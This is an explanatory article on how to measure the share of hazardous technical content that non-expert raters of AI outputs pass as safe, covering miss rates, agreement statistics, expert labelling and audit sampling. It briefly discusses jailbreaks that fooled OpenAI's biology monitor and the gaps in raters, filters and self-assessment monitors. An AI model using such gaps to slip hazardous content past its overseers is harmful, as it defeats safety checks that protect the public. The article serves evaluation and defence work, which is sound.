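# Measuring how often non-expert raters miss hazardous technical content

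## What a miss rate is and why technical content produces misses

Companies that build AI chatbots pay large numbers of people to read text and judge, among other things, whether it is harmful. Many of these raters have no training in biology, chemistry or computer security. When the harm in a text is technical, they can follow the instructions exactly and still mark a dangerous item as safe. The miss rate is the share of all truly hazardous items that a rater marks as safe.

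In practice, an item counts as truly hazardous if people who know the field judge it to be, so a miss rate always compares two sets of labels. One set comes from a generalist rater, a person who labels content without training in its technical field, such as a crowdworker or contract annotator. The other comes from one or more specialists, whose label on an item is its expert reference label. A miss is an item that the specialists label hazardous and the generalist passes as safe.

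### Who labels AI outputs, and what for

The workforce is large, and most of it works for the developer indirectly. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports from internal documents that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom review the work of others. Recruiters often ask for few qualifications. Cohere's *Data Annotation Specialist, Generalist* (2026), a job advertisement from a Canadian AI company, describes an entry-level post that requires no degree. Mercor, which supplies contractors to AI developers, has advertised for safety annotators from technical and non-technical backgrounds, with no annotation experience needed. When Cohere recruits safety annotators, it warns them of sexual, violent and psychologically disturbing content, all of which an adult can recognise without specialist training.

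Generalist raters are still given technical content. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, summarising a Guardian investigation, reports that Google raters without special expertise had to check answers on astrophysics, architecture and medicine. The Guardian's text, reproduced in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), adds that raters check whether the responses are safe for the user. Google's contractors could previously skip a prompt if they lacked the expertise to rate it, according to guidelines quoted by Android Authority. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* reports that a directive that came to light in December 2024 changed this and required them to review answers outside their field. The concern at the time was factual accuracy, but a rater who cannot tell whether a chemistry answer is correct will also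 struggle to tell whether it is dangerous.

The effect of a miss depends on how the label is used. Much of the labelling is used for training. Inovia's *Data Annotation Specialist, Safety*, a copy of the Cohere advertisement, tells applicants that their annotations will help prevent unsafe outputs. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a "reward model" to score answers as the raters would, then train the chatbot to earn high scores. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers train reward models to predict the majority label. If most raters passed a dangerous answer, the chatbot learns that the answer was acceptable.

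Developers use other labels to train filters, the classifiers that block text before a user sees it. *MetaHarm* (2025), a study of harmful YouTube videos, observes that crowdworkers frequently label the training data for classifiers, while experts often supply the gold standard. A filter trained on misses will let the same kind of text through. Evaluations also depend on labels. In *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, human annotators supply the "ground truth" for the models that grade other models, so a hazard the annotators miss can be left out of the grade, making the tested system look safer than it is.

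### How a hazard escapes a lay reader

Unlike a threat or a slur, a technical hazard may not be visible in the text, because the danger depends on facts about the world that the text doesn't state.

The hazard in technical content often depends on one detail. Two laboratory procedures can be identical except for a single value, and that value can decide whether the procedure works. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of hazardous scientific questions, builds this into its scoring. For each question, it lists ten requirements that a workable answer would have to meet and marks as "blockers" those on which the core of the procedure depends. An answer that fails even one blocker gets a low rating for executability, meaning how far someone could carry it out, however fluent and detailed the rest may be. To a generalist, that answer looks the same as one that meets the blocker.

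The scoring also measures net-new risk, which is how far an answer goes beyond what people could already find and put together themselves. An answer made up entirely of public facts can still rate high if it is the first to combine scattered pieces from several fields into a working whole. Raters need to know the literature to recognize this, and those who don't see only a series of unremarkable statements.

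Vocabulary is a poor guide to whether a question is hazardous. The same benchmark contains 600 questions that use the alarming terms found in the hazardous ones but ask about defence, detection or emergency response. A rater who relies on such terms will flag these questions and miss a dangerous request written in the neutral language of a methods section. *MENTOR* (2025), a framework for finding implicit risks in specialised fields, focuses on requests whose risk is not obvious. Its builders discard queries that are too explicit, and annotators with domain expertise then identify the risk in each remaining query and rate how well hidden it is.

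There is some evidence that lay raters judge prompts by their wording. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people recruited through the crowdwork site Prolific score 150 prompts for harm from 0 to 100. From these, Ghafouri and colleagues picked out pairs of prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words. One pair asked for help in pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. The more alarmingly worded version averaged 79.6, and the more technical, performance-focused version averaged 64.7. Of the 91 people who rated both, 24.2% gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart, and one went from 100 to 0. For a pair about finding weaknesses in software, the averages barely differed, but 22.2% of raters gave scores that far apart. For a harmless pair about the education of bank executives, only 5% did.

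Three pairs are too few to support a firm conclusion. The harmless pair averaged 6.2, near the bottom of the scale, which left its scores little room to move, and the two reactor prompts are arguably not quite equivalent. No specialist scored the prompts either, so the figures show inconsistent judgement rather than a miss rate. Still, Ghafouri and colleagues reasonably conclude that people who rate technical material on reactors or software exploits may lack the expertise to judge how much harm it could do.

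*PluriHarms* also found that prompts involving direct and immediate dangers, such as harm to children or self-harm, drew higher scores in its statistical model, while indirect and institutional harms drew lower ones. This may lead raters to score technical content too low, because the harm in a technical answer typically lies several steps away, in what a capable reader might do with it. The model's prompt features explained about 27% of the variation in scores, so this is only a tendency.

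Limited time and long answers can also cause misses, even among raters who know the subject. The three doctoral candidates who scored answers for *SciHazard* needed 1.47 hours per item on average, plus 0.62 hours for each round of review. No mass labelling operation can spend that long on every item. In *Code Red!* (2025), a study of harmful requests in programming, three of the researchers labelled 1,000 model responses, and one of the two main sources of disagreement was that a labeller had overlooked a brief warning in a long answer. Labellers can overlook a dangerous sentence just as easily as a warning.

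OpenAI has described this problem among red teamers, who are far more skilled than crowdworkers. A developer engages them to attack its model and look for ways around the safeguards. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025), OpenAI wrote that most expert red teamers lack expertise in biological risk and may be unable to judge how harmful a model's output is. Most biologists, in turn, have little experience of breaking models, so OpenAI pairs red teamers with biologists for its most sophisticated tests. Trainers with master's degrees and doctorates in biology also helped create and validate its evaluation data. The post supports the existence of the problem but does not measure how often red teamers misjudge an output. Still, if red teamers may fail to recognise what they have extracted, it would be surprising if contract annotators did better.

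### The four cells and the rates they yield

Each item gets one label from the rater and one from the experts, either "hazardous" or "safe", so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a generalist reviews 10,000 items, 100 of which the experts label hazardous. The generalist catches 60 of those 100 and also flags 99 safe items.

| | Experts: hazardous | Experts: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
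| **Rater flagged it** | 60 (caught) | 99 (false alarms) | 159 |
| **Rater passed it** | 40 (misses) | 9,801 (rightly passed) | 9,841 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

All the basic rates come from dividing one number in this table by another.

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | misses ÷ all items the experts call hazardous | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% |
| False omission rate | misses ÷ all items the rater passed | 40 ÷ 9,841 = 0.41% |
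| False alarm rate | false alarms ÷ all items the experts call safe | 99 ÷ 9,900 = 1% |
| Prevalence | hazardous items ÷ all items | 100 ÷ 10,000 = 1% |
| Accuracy | correct labels ÷ all items | 9,861 ÷ 10,000 = 98.6% |

One minus the miss rate is the rater's sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall; here it is 60%.

When hazards are rare, accuracy mostly measures how well raters handle harmless text. The 40 missed items are 40% of the 100 hazardous items but only 0.4% of all 10,000 items. A quality report based on all 10,000 would show 98.6% of labels correct and recommend no action. A rater who passed every item without reading it would score even higher, at 99% accuracy, with a miss rate of 100%.

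Hazardous content is usually rare. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examined 41,944 pairs of prompts and model responses and found 1,535 (3.66%) with harm of any kind.

The false omission rate has its own proper use. A developer who wants to train on the "safe" pile needs to know how much of that pile is dangerous, and this is the rate that gives the answer. As a verdict on the rater it misleads, because it depends heavily on prevalence. With prevalence *p*, miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*,

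false omission rate = *pm* ÷ [*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

The false omission rate depends on the prevalence of hazardous items, even when the rater's accuracy stays the same. For the rater in the example (*m* = 40%, *f* = 1%), it is 0.41% at a prevalence of 1%, 1.5% at 3.66%, and 29% on a test set that is half hazardous. At 1% prevalence, even a rater who missed every hazard would have a false omission rate of only about 1%, so a low rate may only mean that few items were hazardous. A low rate can also produce many misses in a large set. At 1% prevalence, the rater in the example would pass 4,000 hazardous items in a million.

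The miss rate depends on which kinds of hazards a dataset contains, but it does not depend arithmetically on how common hazardous items are overall. A rater who catches nearly every crude request but hardly any subtle ones will have a low miss rate on a dataset where most hazardous requests are crude and a high one where most are subtle.

### One rater and a pipeline of raters

Developers seldom rely on a single reading. Several people may label the same item, or a reviewer may check the first label. The miss rate that matters for the finished dataset is therefore that of the whole process, which can be much lower or much higher than that of any one person involved.

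How many hazards a group of raters misses depends on the rule for combining their labels and on whether they miss the same items. If three raters each miss 40 of 100 hazardous items and their errors are independent, all three miss a given item with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%. A rule that flags an item when any rater objects would then miss about 6 of the 100. But if 30 of the items are opaque to anyone without training and each rater's other 10 misses are random, the same rule would miss about 30, even though each rater still misses 40.

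| Rule | Misses per 100 hazards, independent errors | Misses per 100 hazards, 30 opaque to all |
|---|---|---|
| One rater alone | 40 | 40 |
| Majority of three | 35 | 34 |
| Any one of three | 6 | 30 |

Adding raters removes misses caused by slips, but not those caused by a lack of knowledge. Even under the most cautious rule, a hundred generalists would still miss the 30 items they don't know enough to recognize. The cautious rule also roughly triples the number of false alarms, from 99 to 294, if they are independent.

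The miss rate counts all misses alike, but the cause of a miss affects whether a second reader is likely to catch it. One contractor told Cox of choosing ratings at random or deliberately picking the worst output. Such errors are damaging, but a second reader has a fair chance of correcting them. When a generalist passes an item because they don't understand it, a second generalist will probably pass it too, even after reading it carefully.

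Majority voting does not reliably cancel random error either, because the errors may skew in one direction. In the *PluriHarms* data, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

A reviewer who sees only flagged items and can overturn the flags cannot recover a miss but can add new ones. If the rater and the reviewer each catch 60% of hazards independently, only 36% of hazards stay flagged, and the miss rate rises from 40% to 64%. Sending disputed items to specialists helps only when there is a dispute. Li, Xiong and colleagues used such a scheme to grade the severity of their questions. Three AI models voted, and ties and refusals went to human experts. Under this scheme, no expert sees an item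 on which every voter makes the same mistake.

### Why agreement among generalists proves little

Reports on labelled datasets rarely give a miss rate. They usually give a measure of agreement between raters. The simplest is percent agreement, the share of items on which raters chose the same label, but it can be misleadingly high when one label dominates. Two people who each flag 1.59% of items, as the rater in the example did, would agree on 96.9% of them even if they flagged at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With observed agreement *A* and the agreement expected by chance *C*, it equals (*A* − *C*) ÷ (1 − *C*), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If those two people agreed on 98% of items, kappa would be only 0.36. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend this correction to larger groups of raters. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction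 Safety via Partial Generation*, two people and an AI judge gave the same label to 90.29% of a sample of 1,050 pairs, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.72. For numerical scores, such as harm from 0 to 100, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between raters or noise.

None of these statistics compares ratings with the right answer. Suppose two generalists both catch the same 60 hazards, miss the same 40 and raise the same 99 false alarms. Their percent agreement is 100% and their kappa is 1, but each has a miss rate of 40%. The case is extreme, but shared gaps in knowledge push real data towards it, because raters with the same gaps tend to miss the same hazards. Low agreement is a useful warning, since raters who contradict each other cannot all be right, but high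 agreement is compatible with any miss rate. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly call a single rater's consistency over time necessary but not sufficient for validity, because a rater can consistently apply a mistaken reading of the criteria.

The count of misses has to come from outside the group of generalist raters. Specialists can relabel items the generalists have already rated, plant items of known hazard among them, or label the same items in parallel. All three methods depend on specialists' labels, and specialists disagree too. In *SciHazard*, doctoral candidates gave each answer a single overall harm score, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.568.

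## Building the expert reference labels

The *SciHazard* candidates agreed much better when Li and colleagues asked them narrower questions about the same answers. Alpha was 0.811 for executability and 0.768 for net-new risk. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker agreement on the harm scale to mixed answers, which can be detailed but minor in their consequences, or alarming in their subject but impossible to carry out. Each expert weighs these qualities differently. A simpler explanation also fits, which is that the narrow scales came with a written definition of every level, while the levels of the harm scale had only names, from "negligible harm" to "extremely high harm".

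### The question and the unit

The developer has to decide what the label means before experts start labeling. People easily confuse whether a topic is sensitive, whether a text is accurate and whether it would help someone do harm. A history of a chemical attack is sensitive and accurate but may not help anyone repeat it. A confident but wrong procedure is sensitive but useless. A correct answer about laboratory equipment may help an attacker a great deal without being sensitive.

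The choice affects the miss rate. Generalists can often tell that a text is about pathogens, so a reference based on topic alone will show few misses and hide the errors the developer is looking for. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a safety report on a model that can browse the web and run code, describes a filter that assesses topic and risk separately. A fast classifier detects whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a second model, the "reasoning monitor", assigns the text to a category of biological risk.

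A question about help must also specify who is being helped. OpenAI considers two routes to harm, one in which the model helps novices and one in which it helps experts. A paragraph that adds nothing to an expert's knowledge may supply what a novice lacks. Li and colleagues define four levels of net-new risk, based partly on effort. The third level covers material that an attacker could otherwise assemble only with a professional background, such as a relevant degree, and days of work.

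Experts also need to know whether to apply the developer's policy or their own judgement. OpenAI acknowledges that its policy boundaries may conflict with expert assessments, because experts don't fully agree on dual-use technologies (those with both legitimate and harmful uses). If generalists follow the policy and experts follow their own views, some of the "misses" will be disputes about the policy. A sensible arrangement is for experts to apply the written policy and record any objection in a separate field.

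The next choice is the unit to label, which may be a sentence, an answer or a whole conversation. Sometimes the text alone is not enough to judge the hazard. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) wrote 46 biology tasks with concealed hazards for *BioSecBench-Refusal*. In one, the request looks like routine laboratory work, and only an attached sequence file reveals the danger. An expert who received only the message would have no grounds for calling it hazardous. Conversations raise a similar problem, because a user can collect pieces of information that are each harmless alone. The specialists OpenAI hired to attack the model could submit several conversations at once and judge them together.

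Whether raters label single answers or whole conversations changes the measured miss rate, even when their skill stays the same. Suppose a rater catches 60% of hazardous answers and each conversation contains two. If the errors are independent and one flag is enough to flag the conversation, the miss rate is 40% by answer and 16% by conversation. Experts and generalists should therefore label the same unit and see the same attachments and earlier messages.

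### Severity tiers

A yes-or-no label can't distinguish a borderline textbook question from a request for help with a weapon, so most technical policies use tiers. Two published schemes for biology show how much the details can differ. One is OpenAI's, which it uses to train models and filter their output. The other comes from *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio that introduces 542 prompts for testing whether AI models refuse dangerous questions and answer harmless ones.

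| | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | BioTIER |
|---|---|---|
| **Highest tier** | Biological weaponization: help with steps unlikely to have any legitimate use | Catastrophe Avoidance (249 prompts): a narrow set of the highest-risk topics |
| **Middle tier** | High-risk dual use: help that meaningfully advances the design, modification, growth or deployment of a self-replicating agent | Biomedical dual-use research of concern (149 prompts): research knowledge with notable potential for misuse |
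| **Lowest tier** | Low-risk dual use: general explanations that would not directly enable laboratory work | Related Biology (144 prompts): harmless biology, including questions close to the boundary |
| **Access to the middle tier** | Vetted customers, under a planned programme | Verified researchers with institutional oversight |

Both schemes withhold the highest tier from ordinary users and leave the lowest open to everyone, and both put attempts to evade DNA order screening in the highest tier. But OpenAI's categories classify text by the assistance it provides, while BioTIER classifies prompts by what the user requests. If a dangerous question gets a vague, harmless answer, the question stays in BioTIER's top tier, but the answer would rank low on OpenAI's scale. Measuring how often raters miss hazardous content in model answers therefore requires tiers that classify answers.

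The category boundaries also differ. OpenAI's middle category covers only self-replicating agents, which excludes toxins, while BioTIER's prompts include toxins and prions. OpenAI presents its three categories as the most important parts of a larger taxonomy, so it may deal with toxins elsewhere. Even so, an expert using only the published definitions could assign the same text to a different tier under each scheme.

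BioTIER's labels come from an unusually careful process. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand, and each prompt needed consensus approval over three rounds of expert review. Marshall and colleagues still warn that the thresholds involve subjective judgement and that edge cases may remain. Because the set includes only prompts on which reviewers agreed, it is probably less ambiguous than everyday text. Its proportions are also artificial, since 73% of the prompts are in the two upper tiers.

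Tiers are easier to apply when they rest on facts an expert can look up. In *SciHazard*, Li and colleagues grade questions on a grid with two axes. The first is how strictly existing rules control the substance or, in computer security, how severe the software flaw is on a standard scale. The second is the question's apparent purpose, from defence to weaponization. Each combination gives one of five severity levels, and ambiguous cases get the higher level. Domain experts who applied this rubric to 360 questions matched the labels of a committee of AI models exactly 91.38% of the time and were never more than one level away. The grid makes labels consistent, but it depends on the control lists, so a new hazard that no list covers yet could get too low a level.

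### Where to draw the line

To calculate a miss rate, the developer has to decide which tiers count as hazardous. Suppose experts put 20 of 100 items in the top tier, 40 in the middle tier and 40 in the lowest. Generalists flag 14 of the 20 top-tier items and 10 of the 40 middle-tier items.

| What counts as hazardous | Hazardous items | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tier only | 20 | 14 | 30% |
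| Top two tiers | 60 | 24 | 60% |

The generalists' labels are identical in both rows, so only the definition of hazardous changes their scores. Their miss rate doubles under the broad definition because it adds the second tier, where they do much worse, missing 30 of 40 items (75%). If they flag nothing in the lowest tier, they raise 10 false alarms among 80 safe items (12.5%) under the narrow definition and none under the broad one.

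The developer has to choose the threshold, preferably before seeing the results, because knowledge of biology cannot settle it. Wintermute and colleagues call the acceptable level of dual-use risk "a sliding scale set by human values", and argue that a consumer chatbot and a restricted platform for verified scientists should not meet the same standard. The developer should give the experts the same threshold that the generalists had in their instructions. Otherwise the miss rate will partly measure the difference between the two sets of instructions.

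Reporting a separate miss rate for each tier is safest. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* similarly recommends that developers break down AI safeguard performance by category of biological risk and report the false alarm rate on harmless prompts. The same format would suit human raters.

### From separate votes to one label

A specialist working outside their subfield may be little better than a generalist. Li and colleagues therefore matched their doctoral candidates to the field of each answer. Wintermute and colleagues drew on 14 specialists in fields from virology to plant biology and tagged every task by technical domain, type of biological agent and biosafety level. Such tags can be used to match items with suitable experts. Experts should also be free to return items they do not feel competent to judge, because an expert's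 guess carries the same weight in the reference as a considered verdict.

The experts then label separately. In *AgentTriage* (2026), a study of how to diagnose security failures in AI agents, two annotators worked through 126 cases independently, without seeing the system's predictions or the expected outcome. A third person settled their disagreements in 17.5% of cases, using the same written rules. Before that stage, Cohen's kappa was 0.786 for the outcome of the case and 0.739 for the main defence involved.

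When measuring a miss rate, it is most important to hide the generalists' labels from the experts. An expert who knows that a generalist has already labeled a text safe may read it less suspiciously. Suppose generalists miss 40 of 100 hazards, and the experts, after seeing the generalists' labels, also miss 10 of those 40. The reference then contains 90 hazards, of which the generalists missed 30, so the measured miss rate falls from 40% to 33% although the generalists have not improved.

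To calibrate, the experts label a practice set separately, compare their answers and rewrite any definition they understood differently, so that they all read the tiers the same way. School essay marking has a well-developed version of this, which *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reproduces in its instructions. Markers receive an "anchor set" of two or three typical, uncontroversial sample essays for each score, and they cannot change the scores of these samples. Hazard labelling probably also needs some borderline samples, with the reasons for each decision, because experts are likely to disagree most about those. The practice items should stay out of the final set, since experts who have discussed an item can no longer label it independently.

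The last step is adjudication, in which a third expert can decide, as in *AgentTriage*, or the original experts can discuss the evidence until they agree. Either way, the developer should keep every original vote, along with the expert's reasons and the version of the policy that applied. The final label doesn't show whether the experts were unanimous or split two to one, and their disagreement limits how precisely anyone can know the miss rate. Storing the tier each expert chose, rather than only "hazardous" or "safe", also lets the developer recalculate the labels if it moves the threshold, without going back to the experts.

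### An expert-labelled test on hard cases

OpenAI used expert labels to test the reasoning monitor in ChatGPT agent. Biology experts labelled each example by hand and "cross calibrated" the labels, though the company does not explain how. The monitor had to separate the upper two tiers, weaponization and high-risk dual-use content, from other biology conversations, so those tiers counted as hazardous. It missed 16.2% of the hazardous examples (a recall of 0.838), and about 35% of its flags were on acceptable text (a precision of 0.647). OpenAI says it accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous content.

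OpenAI deliberately made the test difficult, so these figures do not show how often the monitor misses hazards in ordinary use. The test included jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor, and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. The earlier version would have scored zero on those jailbreaks, however well it did on everyday traffic, because they were selected for having fooled it.

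The everyday miss rate depends on how many real hazards resemble the hard ones. If the monitor caught 98% of plain hazards and 83.8% of hard ones, and a tenth of all hazards were hard, it would miss 3.4% overall. If half were hard, it would miss 9.1%. The everyday rate could also exceed the 16.2% missed on hard hazards, because the test could include only tricks that OpenAI already knew about. Precision on the test is an even weaker guide to everyday precision, since it depends on how much of the test set is hazardous.

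Other results for the same model show how strongly the choice of test affects a score. The model produced no unsafe answers on OpenAI's standard set of requests for help with violent wrongdoing, but 6.7% of its answers were unsafe on a harder set in the same category. For a test of gender bias, OpenAI divides the measured result by ten because it considers the prompts about ten times as challenging as normal traffic. It applies no such correction to the biology monitor, and calculating one would require data from ordinary traffic.

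OpenAI tested its topic classifier on a sample that represented ordinary traffic and measured a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737. But the labels in that test were synthetic and recorded only whether the content was about biology. Measuring an everyday miss rate requires expert labels on ordinary traffic. The other test had expert labels, but its sample did not represent ordinary traffic, so neither test can provide that rate.

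The size of the test also matters, and OpenAI gives neither the number of examples nor the number of experts. A recall of 0.838 would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points with 100 hazardous examples and about 2 with 1,000.

### Lists of critical details

Experts can do some of their work in advance. For each type of request, an expert lists the few critical details, much like the blockers in *SciHazard*, and another rater checks which of them are present. Checking for a listed detail takes less knowledge than realising unaided that it matters.

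Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026), in *BioDisclose*, collected human labels for 250 AI responses to biomedical requests. Each scenario had five critical details. Two annotators, working independently and without seeing an automated evaluator's label, marked each detail as disclosed, partially implied or absent. They also noted whether the response named specific materials, gave quantities or conditions, and set out steps in order. They then rated the response on a four-level scale from refusal to a complete workflow. If a response began with a refusal but then revealed technical content, they rated the content. Disagreements went to adjudication.

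The annotators' Cohen's kappa was 0.932, which is very high for this kind of work. Zhu and colleagues describe the annotators' task in detail but say nothing about their training. The figure is therefore not evidence that biologists agree with each other, nor clear evidence that laypeople can apply an expert's list. The sample probably also raised kappa, because it deliberately covered all four levels and kappa tends to be higher when no single label dominates.

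Other evidence that lists can replace knowledge comes mainly from AI graders. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that small models could grade well when they had an official answer. Their reliability was 0.888 with the official answer alone and 0.880 with the full rubric. With neither, they had to work out the answer themselves, and ability mattered again. Human raters may well behave similarly, but they can also misread a list. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), one of the researchers stood in for a non-expert and applied rubrics for images of objects such as a guide cane. This annotator didn't know the background behind one criterion and thought it forbade any embellishment, which its designer had not intended. Agreement with the other annotator was 0.88 for one object but only 0.64 for the guide cane.

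Even perfect agreement would not show that a list is right. If the specialist left out a crucial detail, all raters who follow the list will mark an answer containing that detail as safe. They will also all mark an answer as dangerous if it includes all the listed details but gets them wrong. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what the responses disclosed, not whether it was correct or feasible.

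Another reason for caution is that their automated evaluator matched the adjudicated labels on 91.2% of responses by applying fixed rules to signs such as quantities, materials and ordered steps. The levels may therefore reflect visible technical detail more than actual danger. The evaluator's worst errors came at the border between general discussion and technical disclosure, where it could mistake irrelevant numbers for operational ones and overlook useful information that contained no numbers, as a lay rater could easily do too.

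Research on AI judges also shows that agreement can rise for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) found that giving AI judges the same scoring headings, with no further content, more than doubled their agreement. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric made AI judges agree more with one another but not with people.

A better test of a list is to have specialists who have never seen it label a sample of the same answers. If they label an answer hazardous and it would not be hazardous according to the list, that suggests the list is missing a detail. A second specialist could also write a list independently, and the differences between the two would show how much a list depends on who wrote it.

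### Security and expert hours

Building a reference concentrates dangerous material in one place, and the labelling sometimes creates more of it. The *SciHazard* experts had to turn the harmful content of each answer into an action guide of at least 200 words and then identify what would stop the guide from working. Notes like these, or a list of critical details, can be more dangerous than the answer they assess. Where a tier and a few ticked boxes are enough, it is safer not to collect free-text notes.

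Researchers can also store the text and the labels in separate files. The analyst needs only item numbers and labels to calculate a miss rate, so they don't have to read the hazardous text. The experts do need the original text, because redaction may remove the detail that makes it dangerous.

Research groups differ in how much of their data they release. Wintermute and colleagues have released two of their 107 tasks and restrict access to the rest. The prompts from SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* are available on request to AI developers and verified biosecurity researchers. Zhu and colleagues plan to release labels separately from text, redact detailed responses where necessary and withhold complete workflows from the public. Applicants for restricted material would have to explain why they want it and how they will protect it. Li and colleagues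 say they have made their full dataset public.

Expert time is the other main constraint. With two rounds of review, the *SciHazard* figures come to 2.71 hours per answer, or about 469 hours for all 173 answers. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost roughly $47,000. If the 1.47 hours of initial work is the time for each of the three experts, the total rises to about 977 hours.

Rare hazards make this much worse, because at a prevalence of 1%, a developer would have to label about 10,000 randomly chosen items to find 100 hazardous ones. At 2.71 hours each, that would take 27,100 hours, or more than 13 years of full-time work for one person. Harmless items should go much faster than the high-risk answers in *SciHazard*, but even at five minutes each, 10,000 items would take 833 hours.

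## Auditing past labels with expert relabelling

Generalists have usually labelled a developer's text already, and their flags show where many of the hazards are. In a re-annotation audit, experts relabel a sample of these items, and the developer compares the two sets of labels. The comparison reflects the generalists' usual performance because they worked under ordinary conditions, without knowing which items experts would check. Choosing which items the experts relabel is the hard part of the audit.

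### Why experts must see passed items

Many quality checks start with the flagged items, because there are few of them and an unjustified flag tends to draw complaints. A check limited to flagged items can measure false alarms but can't find misses, because every miss is among the items that raters passed. If generalists flag 1,000 of 100,000 items, experts who relabel those 1,000 might confirm 600 and reject 400. The experts would get the same result whether the other 99,000 items contained no hazards or 5,000.

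Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. A doctor is less likely to order the biopsy or surgery that would settle the diagnosis after a negative first test. Patients whose illness the test missed therefore tend to be left out of the figures, which makes the test look more sensitive than it is.

Relabelling some passed items doesn't remove the bias if the analyst then pools all the labels without weighting them. Suppose experts relabel 200 of the flagged items and find 120 hazards, then relabel 500 of the passed items and find 2. The generalists missed 2 of the 122 hazards, which looks like a miss rate of 1.6%. But the experts read 1 in 5 of the flagged items and only 1 in 198 of the passed items, so each hazard they found represents 5 among the flagged items or 198 among the passed items. With those weights, the estimated miss rate is about 40%.

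The weights are valid only if the experts' items were drawn at random, with every passed item having a known, nonzero chance of selection. Items picked because users complained about them or raters disagreed on them probably contain more hazards than average, and nobody can say how many other items each one represents. Experts may still want to read these items to clean up the dataset, but the results don't belong in the estimate.

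A similar bias arises when the reference consists of another system's flags. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's Claude models assess the safety of each conversation right after responding. On one model, Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful. The other 22% is a miss rate only relative to that classifier. If there were 100 harmful conversations and the classifier correctly flagged 80, self-assessment would catch about 62 of those 80. It could catch anywhere from 62 to 82 of the full 100, depending on how many of the classifier's 20 misses it flagged. Such misses can matter in practice, since Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

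### A basic audit

The calculation behind the 40% figure takes two random samples, one from each pile.

| | Items | Experts relabel | Experts find hazardous | Estimate for the whole pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 1,000 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 600 caught |
| **Passed** | 99,000 | 500 | 2 (0.4%) | 396 missed |

The estimated miss rate is 396 ÷ (396 + 600), or 39.8%.

This figure depends on just two hazards that the experts found among the 500 passed items. If they had found one, the estimate would have been 25%, and if they had found three, it would have been 50%. Even if the true share of hazards among passed items is 0.4%, about 13% of random samples of 500 would contain none, and a developer who drew one of those samples would estimate a miss rate of zero.

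A confidence interval shows how wide the uncertainty is. For counts this small, statisticians often use the "exact" (Clopper–Pearson) method. Its upper limit is the true share at which only 2.5% of samples would contain two hazards or fewer, and its lower limit is the share at which only 2.5% would contain two or more. For 2 in 500, the limits are 0.048% and 1.44%. Among 99,000 items, that means 48 to about 1,420 missed hazards, so the miss rate could be from 7% to 70%. The more familiar "plus or minus" formula is unsuitable here because its range, 0.4% ± 0.55%, extends below zero.

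Uncertainty about the flagged items affects the estimated miss rate much less. The exact interval for 120 in 200 is about 53% to 67%, or 530 to 670 hazards caught, which puts the miss rate between 37% and 43%. A developer with spare expert hours should therefore spend nearly all of them on passed items.

Ignoring the flags and drawing one sample from the whole dataset doesn't help either. Among 700 random items, experts would find about 7 hazards, of which the generalists would have missed about 3. The exact interval for a miss rate of 3 in 7 runs from 10% to 82%.

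Lawyers face the same problem in litigation, where one side may have to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones. After software or junior reviewers have sorted the collection, lawyers commonly draw a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate what share of them are relevant. They call this share "elusion", or the false omission rate. Elusion can be low even when the review missed a large share of the relevant documents, so lawyers also have to estimate how many relevant documents the review found and compare that with the number it missed.

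### How many labels are enough

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, similarly requires social media platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy" and the possible error rate of their automated moderation. The Act doesn't define accuracy. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) argues that it should mean precision (the share of removals that were justified) and recall.

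Wei and colleagues argue that a regulator needs to see wrongful removals and missed hate speech separately. Their legal reason is that removing a lawful post interferes with freedom of expression, while leaving up illegal hate speech fails the people it targets. Their statistical reason is that a high accuracy rate can hide how much toxic content a filter misses. They built a simple filter from ten keywords and ran it on about 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of which were toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments. The European Commission's draft reporting templates at the time asked for an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate", so a platform with this filter could have reported nearly 95% accuracy.

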